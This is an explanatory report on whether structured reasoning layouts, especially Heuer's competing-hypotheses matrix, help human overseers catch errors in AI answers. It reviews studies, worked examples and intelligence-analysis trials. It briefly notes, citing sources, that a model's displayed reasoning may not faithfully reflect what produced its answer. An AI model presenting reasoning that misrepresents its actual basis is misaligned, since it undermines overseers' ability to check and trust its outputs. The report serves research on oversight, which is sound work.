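# Do structured reasoning formats help people oversee AI and catch its errors?

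## What are structured reasoning formats, and how can their help be measured?

A structured reasoning format is a required layout that splits an answer into labelled parts (hypotheses, evidence, premises, steps) and shows how the parts relate. Several research groups have proposed that AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, should present important answers in this way to help with oversight. Mistakes should be easier to find when the parts are visible to the overseer, the person or program that decides whether to accept the answer.

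Structured formats are usually compared with the chain of thought, a model's reasoning in ordinary step-by-step text. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) designed a tool for chains of dozens to more than a hundred steps. They began by asking nine experienced users to look for errors in a plain chain of thought. Four could not trace premises to conclusions, and others complained of length, repetition and sudden jumps.

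The proposed replacements take a few standard forms. A hypothesis set is an explicit list of rival explanations or answers, ideally with the evidence for and against each. A competing-hypotheses matrix is a table of hypotheses against items of evidence, in which each cell shows how well the item fits the hypothesis. The matrix comes from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. They fill in the table and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A dependency map is a diagram or set of cross-references showing which claims or steps depend on which others. A dependency map that lays out an argument, with boxes for claims and arrows for support and objection, is called an argument map.

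*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines the dependency map formally as a graph G = (V, E) without loops. Each node in V holds a subquestion, its answer and pointers to the supporting evidence. An edge from node i to node j means that step j needs the answer from step i, so a wrong answer at i passes to every step downstream.

### The hope behind the proposal

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2025) argue that nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons, so society judges people on the arguments they can set out and defend. They want to hold models to the same standard. Their software turns a model's prose into a graph of claims that support or attack one another, then adds known facts as extra nodes so that any claim that conflicts with a fact stands out.

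Other proposals address unstated premises. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assistants display "load-bearing" premises, those whose truth decides what to do. In the paper's example, a physics student scores 85% on drills, and the teacher prepares to move on, assuming that drill scores show understanding. But the student cannot explain the idea or apply it to a new case. The proposed assistant would show the teacher's premise, mark it as contested and suggest a short test.

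*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a dependency map with an ACH-style matrix. Its labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used "warrant" for the often unstated rule that makes evidence relevant to a claim. In one scenario, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and no source states the warrant linking results in mice to patients. The map shows this warrant in its own box, so the researcher can question it. The designers wrote the scenario themselves, so it illustrates how the system is meant to help but doesn't test whether it does.

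*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a 2026 Cipher Brief article by people who build intelligence programmes, makes a related complaint about finished reports: the alternatives an analyst considered "do not travel with the document". It proposes delivering the whole structure of judgements instead, but warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion.

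*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before its answer, from the form in which a user sees it. Whatever the layout, both may have low faithfulness, which is the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what produced the answer. An overseer can still check whether the displayed argument holds up, and a layout might make that easier.

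### One wrong answer in four layouts

Suppose an online shop's checkout fails one afternoon, and the owner asks a model why. The shop's log shows that errors began at 14:05, that only card payments failed, and that engineers installed a new version of the software, with a changed card form, at 14:20. Another shop that uses the same payment company had no trouble. The model answers that the new version caused the failure. Its only mistake is to place the installation before the failure, when it came fifteen minutes after.

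As a chain of thought, the answer runs:

1. The checkout errors began at 14:05.
2. Engineers had installed a new version of the software shortly before.
3. The new version changed the card form, and only card payments failed.
4. Another shop with the same payment company had no trouble, so the payment company is not at fault.
5. The new version caused the errors, and the owner should remove it.

Anyone who compares step 2 with the log will find the mistake at once. But nothing in the text marks step 2 as the one to check, and the only other explanation is raised and dropped in one sentence.

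As a hypothesis set:

- Hypothesis A, the new version. For: engineers installed it shortly before the errors; it changed the card form. Against: nothing.
- Hypothesis B, a fault at the payment company. For: only card payments failed. Against: another shop with the same company had no trouble.

The reader now sees that B has something in its favour and that the model found nothing against A, which might prompt a second look. But the reader cannot see an explanation that the model never listed, such as an expired security certificate on the card page, and nothing in the format shows that it is missing. Omissions are hard to catch anyway. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in an earlier study caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions.

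As a matrix:

| Evidence | A: new version | B: payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers installed the new version shortly before the errors | fits | neutral |
| Only card payments failed | fits | fits |
| Another shop with the same payment company had no trouble | neutral | does not fit |

A reader can see at a glance that the row on card payments fits both hypotheses. It therefore has no diagnosticity, which is the strength with which an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. The wrong time is harder to see here than in the chain of thought, because it is in a row label, while the judgements are in the cells. The cells in that row all follow correctly from the label. With the correct time, "fits" would become "does not fit". That would rule out the change as the cause, since a change at 14:20 cannot cause a failure at 14:05.

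As a dependency map, in cross-references:

- Claim 1: errors began at 14:05 (source: log).
- Claim 2: engineers installed the new version before 14:05 (source: log).
- Claim 3: the new version could have broken card payments (source: log).
- Claim 4: the payment company is not at fault (source: one other shop).
- Claim 5: the new version caused the errors (rests on 1, 2, 3 and 4).
- Claim 6: the owner should remove the new version (rests on 5).

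The map shows that the recommendation fails if claim 2 is false, and that claim 4 rests entirely on a single shop. An overseer can check claim 2 in seconds if it links to the line in the log. But all the cross-references are correct, so an overseer who checks only those will approve the answer. The map also gives no argument that the payment company is at fault.

The layout affects how likely an overseer is to check the incorrect time and how much work the check takes, but no layout marks the time as incorrect.

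### How a layout could help, and how it could harm

One possible benefit is that a map can direct the overseer to the claim on which the most depends when time is short. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts against company accounts. When the reviewer could look up only one line, it picked the defective one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

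A structured format can also make each check easier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that comparing two entries in a conference schedule is easy, while verifying a long proof in one pass may exceed a reviewer's attention, knowledge or time. They prove that under certain conditions a series of small checks can meet error targets that one big check with the same effort cannot. However, each added check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim will pass ten checks in a row only about 60% of the time.

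The remaining benefit is that a required list makes the model present alternatives. If it must fill a slot for hypothesis B, it has to write more about the payment company than a dismissal, and the overseer then has two accounts to compare.

However, structured formats can also give people more to read. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed ten people early diagrams of model reasoning before building their system. One participant said, "I still had to read a lot of text", and others found that the diagram had too many boxes or needed constant dragging around the screen.

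An overseer may also spend the available time checking arrows and cells when the error is in a label. Splitting up an argument can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Structured formats can also create unearned confidence, because a filled-in matrix looks like careful analysis whatever its cells contain. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that a graph makes flawed reasoning seem more credible than it is, and Lim and colleagues warn that structure may increase people's trust without leading them to check more.

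### What to measure

To find out which of these effects is stronger, an experimenter gives people a mixture of right and wrong answers in different layouts, then records which answers they flag as wrong and how long they spend on each. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that people flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that they flag. Localisation is pointing to the step where the error lies. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked for the step as well as the verdict, partly because a verdict of "incorrect" can be a guess.

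Trust needs a separate measure, since what matters is whether it tracks correctness. Wang and colleagues define:

- appropriate trust = (correct answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers
- over-trust = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers
- under-trust = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

Over-trust is the same as the miss rate, and under-trust is close to the false-alarm rate. Lim and colleagues also ask people how far they would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it first. These ratings record a feeling, and they become informative when an experimenter compares them with the share of answers people judged correctly.

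A detection rate means little alone, because an overseer who flags everything detects every error. The prevalence of errors, meaning the share of answers that are wrong, also matters. In an invented example, people using layout X detect 80% of errors and raise false alarms on 20% of correct answers, while people using layout Y detect 90% and raise false alarms on 40%. The table shows the results over 100 answers.

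| | Errors caught | False alarms | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 answers wrong, layout X | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| 90 of 100 answers wrong, layout Y | 81 | 4 | 87 |
| 10 of 100 answers wrong, layout X | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| 10 of 100 answers wrong, layout Y | 9 | 36 | 63 |

Y looks clearly better when most answers are wrong. When few are wrong, it catches one more error but raises 18 more false alarms, and only 9 of its 45 flags are justified. If p is the prevalence of wrong answers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the justified share of flags is pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f). Y might still be the right choice if a missed error were disastrous, but the detection rates aren't enough to determine that.

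In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each participant judged nine wrong explanations and one correct one. Rejecting everything would have scored 90%, more than the 85.6% participants averaged with the best layout. Blind rejection is less likely to inflate the localisation scores, since participants also had to identify the step containing the error. Because each participant saw only one correct explanation, the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms.

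People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data, with fewer misses and more false alarms as prevalence rose. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Checking an argument differs from searching an image, but a study with many planted errors probably overstates the share of errors people would catch when overseeing a model that is usually right.

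The same calculation includes time. In the test that *Counting the Bandages* describes, a full check takes 27 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every draft saves time only if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. A layout that cut the full check to 9 minutes would lower that threshold to 1.5%, so it could be useful even if it didn't raise anyone's detection rate.

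### Filling in a structure and reading a finished one

Somebody who fills in a matrix has to think of the hypotheses, look for evidence and decide on every cell, while somebody who reads a finished one is given all those decisions. If the benefit of the technique comes from the effort of making them, the reader may get none of it. But the reader might have a different advantage, since people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at scrutinising their own, according to psychological work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

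Most of the older evidence, on ACH and argument mapping, comes from people who built the structure themselves. People overseeing AI mostly read a structure instead, because the model chooses the hypotheses, writes the row labels and draws the arrows. Results from analysts who fill in their own tables, good or bad, therefore don't automatically carry over to overseers who receive a table from a model.

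In some systems, the model and the user share the work of filling in the format. In GroundWork, the model can only propose changes to the working argument, and a person must accept each one before it takes effect. Vink and colleagues also let the user overrule the model's judgement in any cell of the matrix, or set aside a piece of evidence to see whether the conclusion still holds. Sharing the work this way saves the overseer less time than leaving it all to the model.

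## How does a competing-hypotheses matrix work, and does its scoring give the right answer?

Heuer devised the matrix after a dispute at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) over whether Yuri Nosenko, a defector from the Soviet KGB, was genuine or the KGB had sent him to deceive the agency. The answer affected whether to suspect a Soviet mole inside the CIA, and whether to believe that Moscow had no part in President Kennedy's assassination. Heuer had worked in the CIA's operations branch for 24 years before moving to its analysis branch in 1975. The CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, an obituary that includes a memoir by his colleague James Bruce, traces ACH to the Nosenko case.

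Heuer read the long case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, but then read the case in Nosenko's favour and found it more persuasive. He concluded that both sides had argued like lawyers, picking evidence that suited the conclusion they wanted. Psychologists call the underlying habit confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight.

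Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, date the method (ACH) to the mid-to-late 1970s. The general idea is older, and the forum essay *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* links it to a "method of multiple working hypotheses" that T. C. Chamberlin described in 1897. In the 1980s, Heuer taught on a CIA course about deception. Bruce, who helped to run the course, recalls one success, in which a graduate of its first run used ACH to show that Libya had tricked American analysts into thinking a fire had disabled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, brought the method to a wider public, and intelligence agencies later made it a standard part of training.

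### The eight steps

In the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), Heuer says that most analysts pick the answer that looks most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They overlook that the same evidence may fit other answers equally well. ACH is meant to make them compare the answers side by side. The steps below follow the chapter and use the five-point rating scale described in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018).

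1. List the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different views. A hypothesis with no evidence for it stays on the list until something counts against it, because a well-planned deception, for example, leaves few traces.
2. List the evidence. This includes the analyst's own assumptions, and things that should have happened if a hypothesis were true but did not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and rate how well that item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent).
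4. Remove items that have no diagnosticity, like the row on card payments in the earlier checkout example. Reword, merge or add hypotheses where the table suggests it.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Test sensitivity, by asking whether the ranking would change if a few critical items were false or had another meaning.
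7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the winner.
8. Name future indicators, which are events that would show the conclusion to be wrong. For the failing checkout, one indicator would be whether the errors continue after the owner removes the new version.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) explain in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that several of these steps address particular forms of confirmation bias. Listing hypotheses discourages analysts from ignoring the alternatives, counting only negative ratings discourages them from piling up support for a favourite, and naming indicators discourages them from watching only for signs that the favourite is right. The version of ACH they describe also adjusts for the credibility of a source. A highly inconsistent item normally counts for 2 points, but for 1.4 if its credibility is low and 2.8 if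 it is high.

### A detainee from one of four tribes

The total in step 5 is hard to check on a real intelligence question, because nobody knows how probable each hypothesis really was. So Mandel and colleagues gave British intelligence analysts an artificial question with an answer that anyone can calculate. Four tribes live in the fictional region of Zuma: the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). The Acanda and Conda are hostile, and the other two are friendly. A government has captured a random inhabitant and given him a truth serum, so the facts about him are certain. The question is which tribe he belongs to.

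The analysts received the percentage of each tribe that has each of twelve features. The table below restates those percentages as the probability of each fact about the detainee, given his tribe. Where he lacks a feature, the probability is one minus the published figure. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion, so the probability that an Acanda does not is 0.10. The ratings in brackets are for the ACH tally further down.

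| Fact about the detainee | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40 | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses social media | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) |
| Has a job | 0.25 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) |
| Does not practise a religion | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Does not come from a large family | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.50 |
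| Lacks schooling up to age 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) |
| Lacks high socio-economic status | 0.25 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) |
| Speaks Zimban | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) |
| Has no political affiliation | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 (0 or −1) |
| Does not have fair skin | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 (0 or −1) |

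Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that says how far evidence should change a belief. It needs two inputs for each hypothesis h. One is the base rate or prior, P(h), which is the probability of h before the evidence comes in, and here equals the tribe's share of the population. The other is the likelihood, P(e | h), the probability of seeing the evidence e if h is true. The rule gives the posterior, the probability of h once the evidence is in:

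P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) ÷ (the sum of P(h) × P(e | h) over all the hypotheses)

If the twelve facts are independent within each tribe, multiplying the numbers in a tribe's column gives the likelihood of all twelve together. For the Acanda this is 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 9.27 in a million. Multiplying by the base rate of 0.05 gives 0.46 in a million. The same steps give 0.82, 2.56 and 1.71 in a million for the other tribes. Dividing each of the four figures by their sum, 5.56 in a million, gives the posterior probabilities.

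| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Likelihood of all twelve facts, per million | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Base rate × likelihood, per million | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Posterior | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| ACH tally | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 or −9 |

If Zuma had 100 million inhabitants, about 46 Acanda, 82 Bango, 256 Conda and 171 Dengo would match the detainee on every point. He is one of those roughly 556 people, 46% of whom are Conda. Conda is therefore his most likely tribe, but the probability that he belongs to a hostile tribe is 54%.

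Mandel and colleagues do not publish an ACH tally for the task, so the one in the last row is a new calculation from their figures. It counts a probability of 0.10 as highly inconsistent (−2), 0.25 as inconsistent (−1), and 0.50 or more as 0. The Acanda, Bango and Conda columns each have two ratings of −2 and three of −1, though in different rows, for a total of −7. The Dengo column has the same total, unless the analyst treats 0.40 as mildly inconsistent, which lowers it to −9.

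As a result, three or four tribes tie even though their posterior probabilities range from 8% to 46%. On the stricter reading of 0.40, the Dengo rank last when they should rank second.

Some other rating rules do better. Counting minuses without weights, as in Heuer's chapter, gives five for each tribe, so the tie remains. Deleting evidence in step 4 can break the tie. Having a job and lacking high status are both unlikely in every tribe, so an analyst who marks cells only as consistent or inconsistent would mark both rows inconsistent for every tribe and might delete them. The totals then become −5 for the Acanda and Bango, −3 for the Conda, and −3 or −5 for the Dengo, which puts the Conda in the lead, alone or tied with the Dengo.

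But although the deletion happens to help, it is a mistake, because each of the two facts is 2.5 times as probable for an Acanda or Bango as for a Conda or Dengo. Without them, Bayes' rule would put the combined probability of the Acanda and Bango at under 5%, when it should be 23%.

### What the scoring leaves out

The ratings and the tally both leave out base rates. The Conda are the most likely tribe only because there are six times as many of them as there are Acanda. If the four tribes were equally large, the Acanda would lead slightly, with 36% to the Conda's 33%. An analyst could add tribe size as a thirteenth row. With ratings of −2 for the Acanda, −1 for the Bango and 0 for the others, the Conda and Dengo would tie, or the Conda would lead alone if 0.40 counts as −1. But the procedure doesn't include that row, so adding it depends on the analyst knowing that base rates matter.

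The tally also ignores supporting evidence. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five items of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH ranks B higher because −1 is closer to zero than −2. If the ratings stand for likelihoods like those in the tribe table (+2 for 0.90, +1 for 0.75, 0 for 0.50, −1 for 0.25 and −2 for 0.10), the likelihoods multiply to 0.066 for A and 0.023 for B. If the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, A would now be almost three times as probable as B, and ACH's ranking would be wrong.

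Ignoring the positive ratings would do no harm if the negative ones were fine-grained enough. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and since no probability is above 1, each item of evidence then either lowers a hypothesis's score or leaves it unchanged. In base 2, a likelihood of 0.90 subtracts 0.15 points, 0.50 subtracts 1, 0.25 subtracts 2 and 0.10 subtracts 3.3. Subtracting these penalties from the logarithm of each tribe's base rate puts the four tribes in the right order, so Heuer's instinct to count only penalties has some mathematical basis. But the ACH scale subtracts nothing for either 0.50 or 0.90, so a hypothesis that strongly predicts the evidence scores no better than one that gives it a 50% chance. Dhami and colleagues also blame the five-point scale for part of ACH's tendency to produce ties.

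Critics also object that nobody has defined "consistent". It could mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or only that the two seem to go together. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example in which inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Krypton is a sign of uranium enrichment, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst may rate the finding as consistent with a secret weapons programme and conclude that one probably exists, when the gas may have come from a pipeline test.

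Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such country in ten has a programme, and that inspectors would find krypton in 90% of countries with a programme and 60% of those without. The probability of krypton given a programme is then 90%, but the probability of a programme given krypton is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. A cell marked "consistent" could mean either probability, and Pope and Jøsang note that Heuer's wording fits both readings. Official guidance also differs. The British handbook quoted by Mandel and colleagues tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, while the American one doesn't define "consistent".

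Dependence between items of evidence is a problem for the tribe calculation itself. In each tribe, being under 40 has the same probability as not practising a religion (0.10 for the Acanda and Bango, 0.90 for the Conda and Dengo). Suppose that in each tribe the people under 40 are exactly those who don't practise a religion, which the percentages allow. Counting both facts would then count the same evidence twice. With one of them removed, Bayes' rule gives 26% for the Acanda, 47% for the Bango, 16% for the Conda and 11% for the Dengo. This changes both the most probable tribe and the answer to whether the man is probably hostile.

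Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that their posteriors assume independence, and defend this by saying that the analysts gave no sign of having considered anything else. That is a fair way to score the task, but rating a matrix one row at a time doesn't prompt an analyst to check whether two rows report the same thing. On real questions they often will, because several reports may come from a single informant.

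Heuer argues for preferring the least contradicted hypothesis because no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, while one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this reasoning comes from a misreading of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by falsifying theories. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. The claim that one country is building a nuclear weapon concerns a particular case, and hardly any single report could refute it. Similarly, the detainee has a job, as only 10% of the Conda do, but that doesn't show that he isn't a Conda.

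The wiki article *analysis of competing hypotheses* records further objections from van Gelder, who proposed replacing the matrix with a format related to the argument map. One is that an item of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis only given other assumptions. In the checkout example, the changed card form supports blaming the new version only if such a change can stop payments, and the matrix has no cell for that assumption. Another is that the matrix can't show arguments about the evidence itself, such as whether the installation time in a row label is right.

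### The defence: a record of reasoning

Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", since some items matter more than others, and warns, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." On this view the total matters little, and the benefit comes from considering every hypothesis against every item and leaving an audit trail that others can examine. If two people disagree, they can use the matrix to find which cell they disagree about. The book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, recommends the format for keeping track of evidence, and adds that assumptions are acceptable as long as analysts state them and test how far the conclusion depends on them.

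The tribe matrix partly supports this. Two analysts who disagree about the Dengo could take about a minute to trace their disagreement to the two cells with 0.40, which would be much harder with two pages of prose. Step 6 would lead them to the same cells, because changing both moves the Dengo from joint first to last.

This reply has two problems. First, Heuer also calls ACH a "proven process" in his chapter and says it raises the odds of a right answer, so it is reasonable to judge the method on accuracy too. Second, he tells analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever they left out until the matrix reflects their best judgement. That is sensible if they had forgotten something, but it also lets a person with a firm opinion adjust the matrix until it supports that opinion, and a reader who sees only the finished version can't tell which happened.

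*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis*, a 2025 article in a CIA journal, classes Heuer's approach as "psychologism", meaning that it concentrates on how the mind works, and argues that analysts also need principles about what justifies a belief. The scoring illustrates this need. An analyst could fill in the tribe matrix without any bias and still get a tie, because the rule for combining the ratings is wrong.

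For an overseer who receives a completed matrix from an AI model, the defence supports reading the cells and disregarding the total.

### Scoring with probabilities

Heuer's chapter suggests that analysts may sometimes replace the pluses and minuses with numbers by estimating, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This would partly fix the scoring, because those numbers are likelihoods. To apply Bayes' rule in full, analysts would then need only to add base rates and account for any dependence between pieces of evidence.

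*Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) takes this further by turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link uncertain facts and each fact has a table of probabilities. Each column of the matrix becomes a hypothesis node, each row becomes an evidence node, and arrows run from hypotheses to evidence. The analyst must give each hypothesis a prior probability, so they can't leave out base rates without noticing.

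Their fictional example concerns a planned terrorist attack on oil facilities near Abadan in Iran. In the matrix, the existence of a pipeline across the border gets a plus under the hypothesis that terrorists will bomb the pipelines, and this plus counts the same as any other. In the network, the analyst can give this item a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false, which makes it 70 times as probable if the hypothesis is true. The network can also represent dependence between pieces of evidence by adding nodes between the hypotheses and the evidence. For the tribes, a node for "belongs to the younger generation" could be placed above both age and religion, so that the two facts no longer count as separate confirmations.

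Pope and Jøsang replace steps 3 to 6 with a calculation in subjective logic, which is related to probability theory and lets analysts record how unsure they are of each judgement. They deal with the ambiguity of "consistent" by dividing the evidence into two kinds. For evidence that could cause the hypothesis to be true, such as a government's motive, the analyst judges how likely the hypothesis is with and without it. For evidence that would result from the hypothesis, such as krypton in the air, the analyst judges how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Considering the false case prompts the analyst to think of the pipelines. Software then calculates the diagnosticity of each item, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which rows to delete.

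Other researchers have tried different mathematics for the same purpose. *A Multinomial-Dirichlet Model for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2008) treats rating evidence as a way to elicit a probability distribution over the hypotheses. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* uses belief functions, which can represent how much weight the evidence carries for and against each hypothesis and how uncertain that weight is.

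All of these variants need more from the analyst than ACH does. The tribe task supplied 48 likelihoods and four base rates, but on a real question the analyst would have to estimate them, and a posterior of 46% built on guesses may look more exact than it is. Valtorta and colleagues had not tried their method in working conditions when they published it. Their automatic conversion from a matrix also starts by giving a plus and a minus the same probability, one divided by the number of items of evidence, so a person still has to supply the numbers that matter.

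## Did competing-hypotheses matrices improve judgement in experiments?

Flawed scoring would matter less if filling in a matrix still improved people's judgement. The fullest test is a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who worked on the problem of the detainee and the four tribes. They were 28 years old on average, with about 14 months in the job. The experimenters randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it. The other half could work as they liked and learned ACH only afterwards.

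Two papers report the results. Dhami and colleagues coded what the analysts wrote while they worked, and Mandel and colleagues scored the analysts' final probabilities. The table shows the results of the coding. Some totals are below 25 because some analysts' notes weren't clear enough to code on every measure.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
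| Noted all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested the sensitivity of the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

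ACH made the analysts more thorough. They overlooked fewer facts, and far more of them checked how much their conclusion depended on particular pieces of evidence. But about a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. With groups this small, a standard calculation gives a range from a gain of 29 percentage points with ACH to a loss of 24. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH improved accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement.

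Every analyst had the size of each tribe on the page, and about half of the untrained group used these base rates. Only three of the trained analysts did, probably because ACH has no step for using them. A required format may lead people to overlook relevant information that has no place in it.

The results also weaken the case for using the matrix as a record of reasoning. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix, so a colleague reading it would have misunderstood why they reached that conclusion. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently to every item of evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check.

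However, the two groups differed less than the terms "trained" and "untrained" imply. Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without prompting, and four more made a list. Their instructions also told them to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which covers much of what ACH teaches. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule to count only contrary evidence, while 19 counted supporting evidence too. The trial therefore mostly compared analysts who were taught to use a matrix with analysts who made their own, and it provides little evidence on how matrices compare with ordinary prose.

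### Better at rating evidence, no better at the answer

The best result for ACH came from a separate question, in which Mandel and colleagues asked all the analysts how useful each of the twelve facts was. They compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of how much each fact improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rating one fact against every tribe before moving to the next may well make it easier to notice which facts distinguish the tribes. An overseer needs the same skill to decide which evidence to check first.

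But this knowledge didn't improve the trained analysts' probabilities. People in the untrained group who rated the facts well also tended to make smaller errors in their final probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this and want the test repeated. They suspect that analysts learn from ACH to examine the evidence carefully, but also learn a poor rule for combining it. That can be only part of the explanation, since most of the trained analysts didn't follow the rule strictly.

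The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average gap between their probabilities for the four tribes and the probabilities from Bayes' rule. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that chance could explain. The man belongs to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. But people tend to give separate possibilities too much probability in total, and the analysts' totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. Chance could explain this difference too.

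Mandel and colleagues also show how analysts who agree about the evidence can get different answers from ACH. Suppose that five items are each rated "inconsistent" (−1) with hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and three items count more strongly against B. An analyst who rates all three "highly inconsistent" (−2) will score B at −6 and prefer A. One who gives only two of them that rating will score B at −5 and see a tie. One who rates all three "inconsistent" will score B at −3 and prefer B. None of these analysts has made a mistake, because the scale doesn't define where "inconsistent" ends and "highly inconsistent" begins.

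### Tests of confirmation bias

Robert Folker published an early experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes his finding as a significant advantage over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls the same result mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. "Mixed" seems the fairer description. Several teams measured confirmation bias instead of accuracy.

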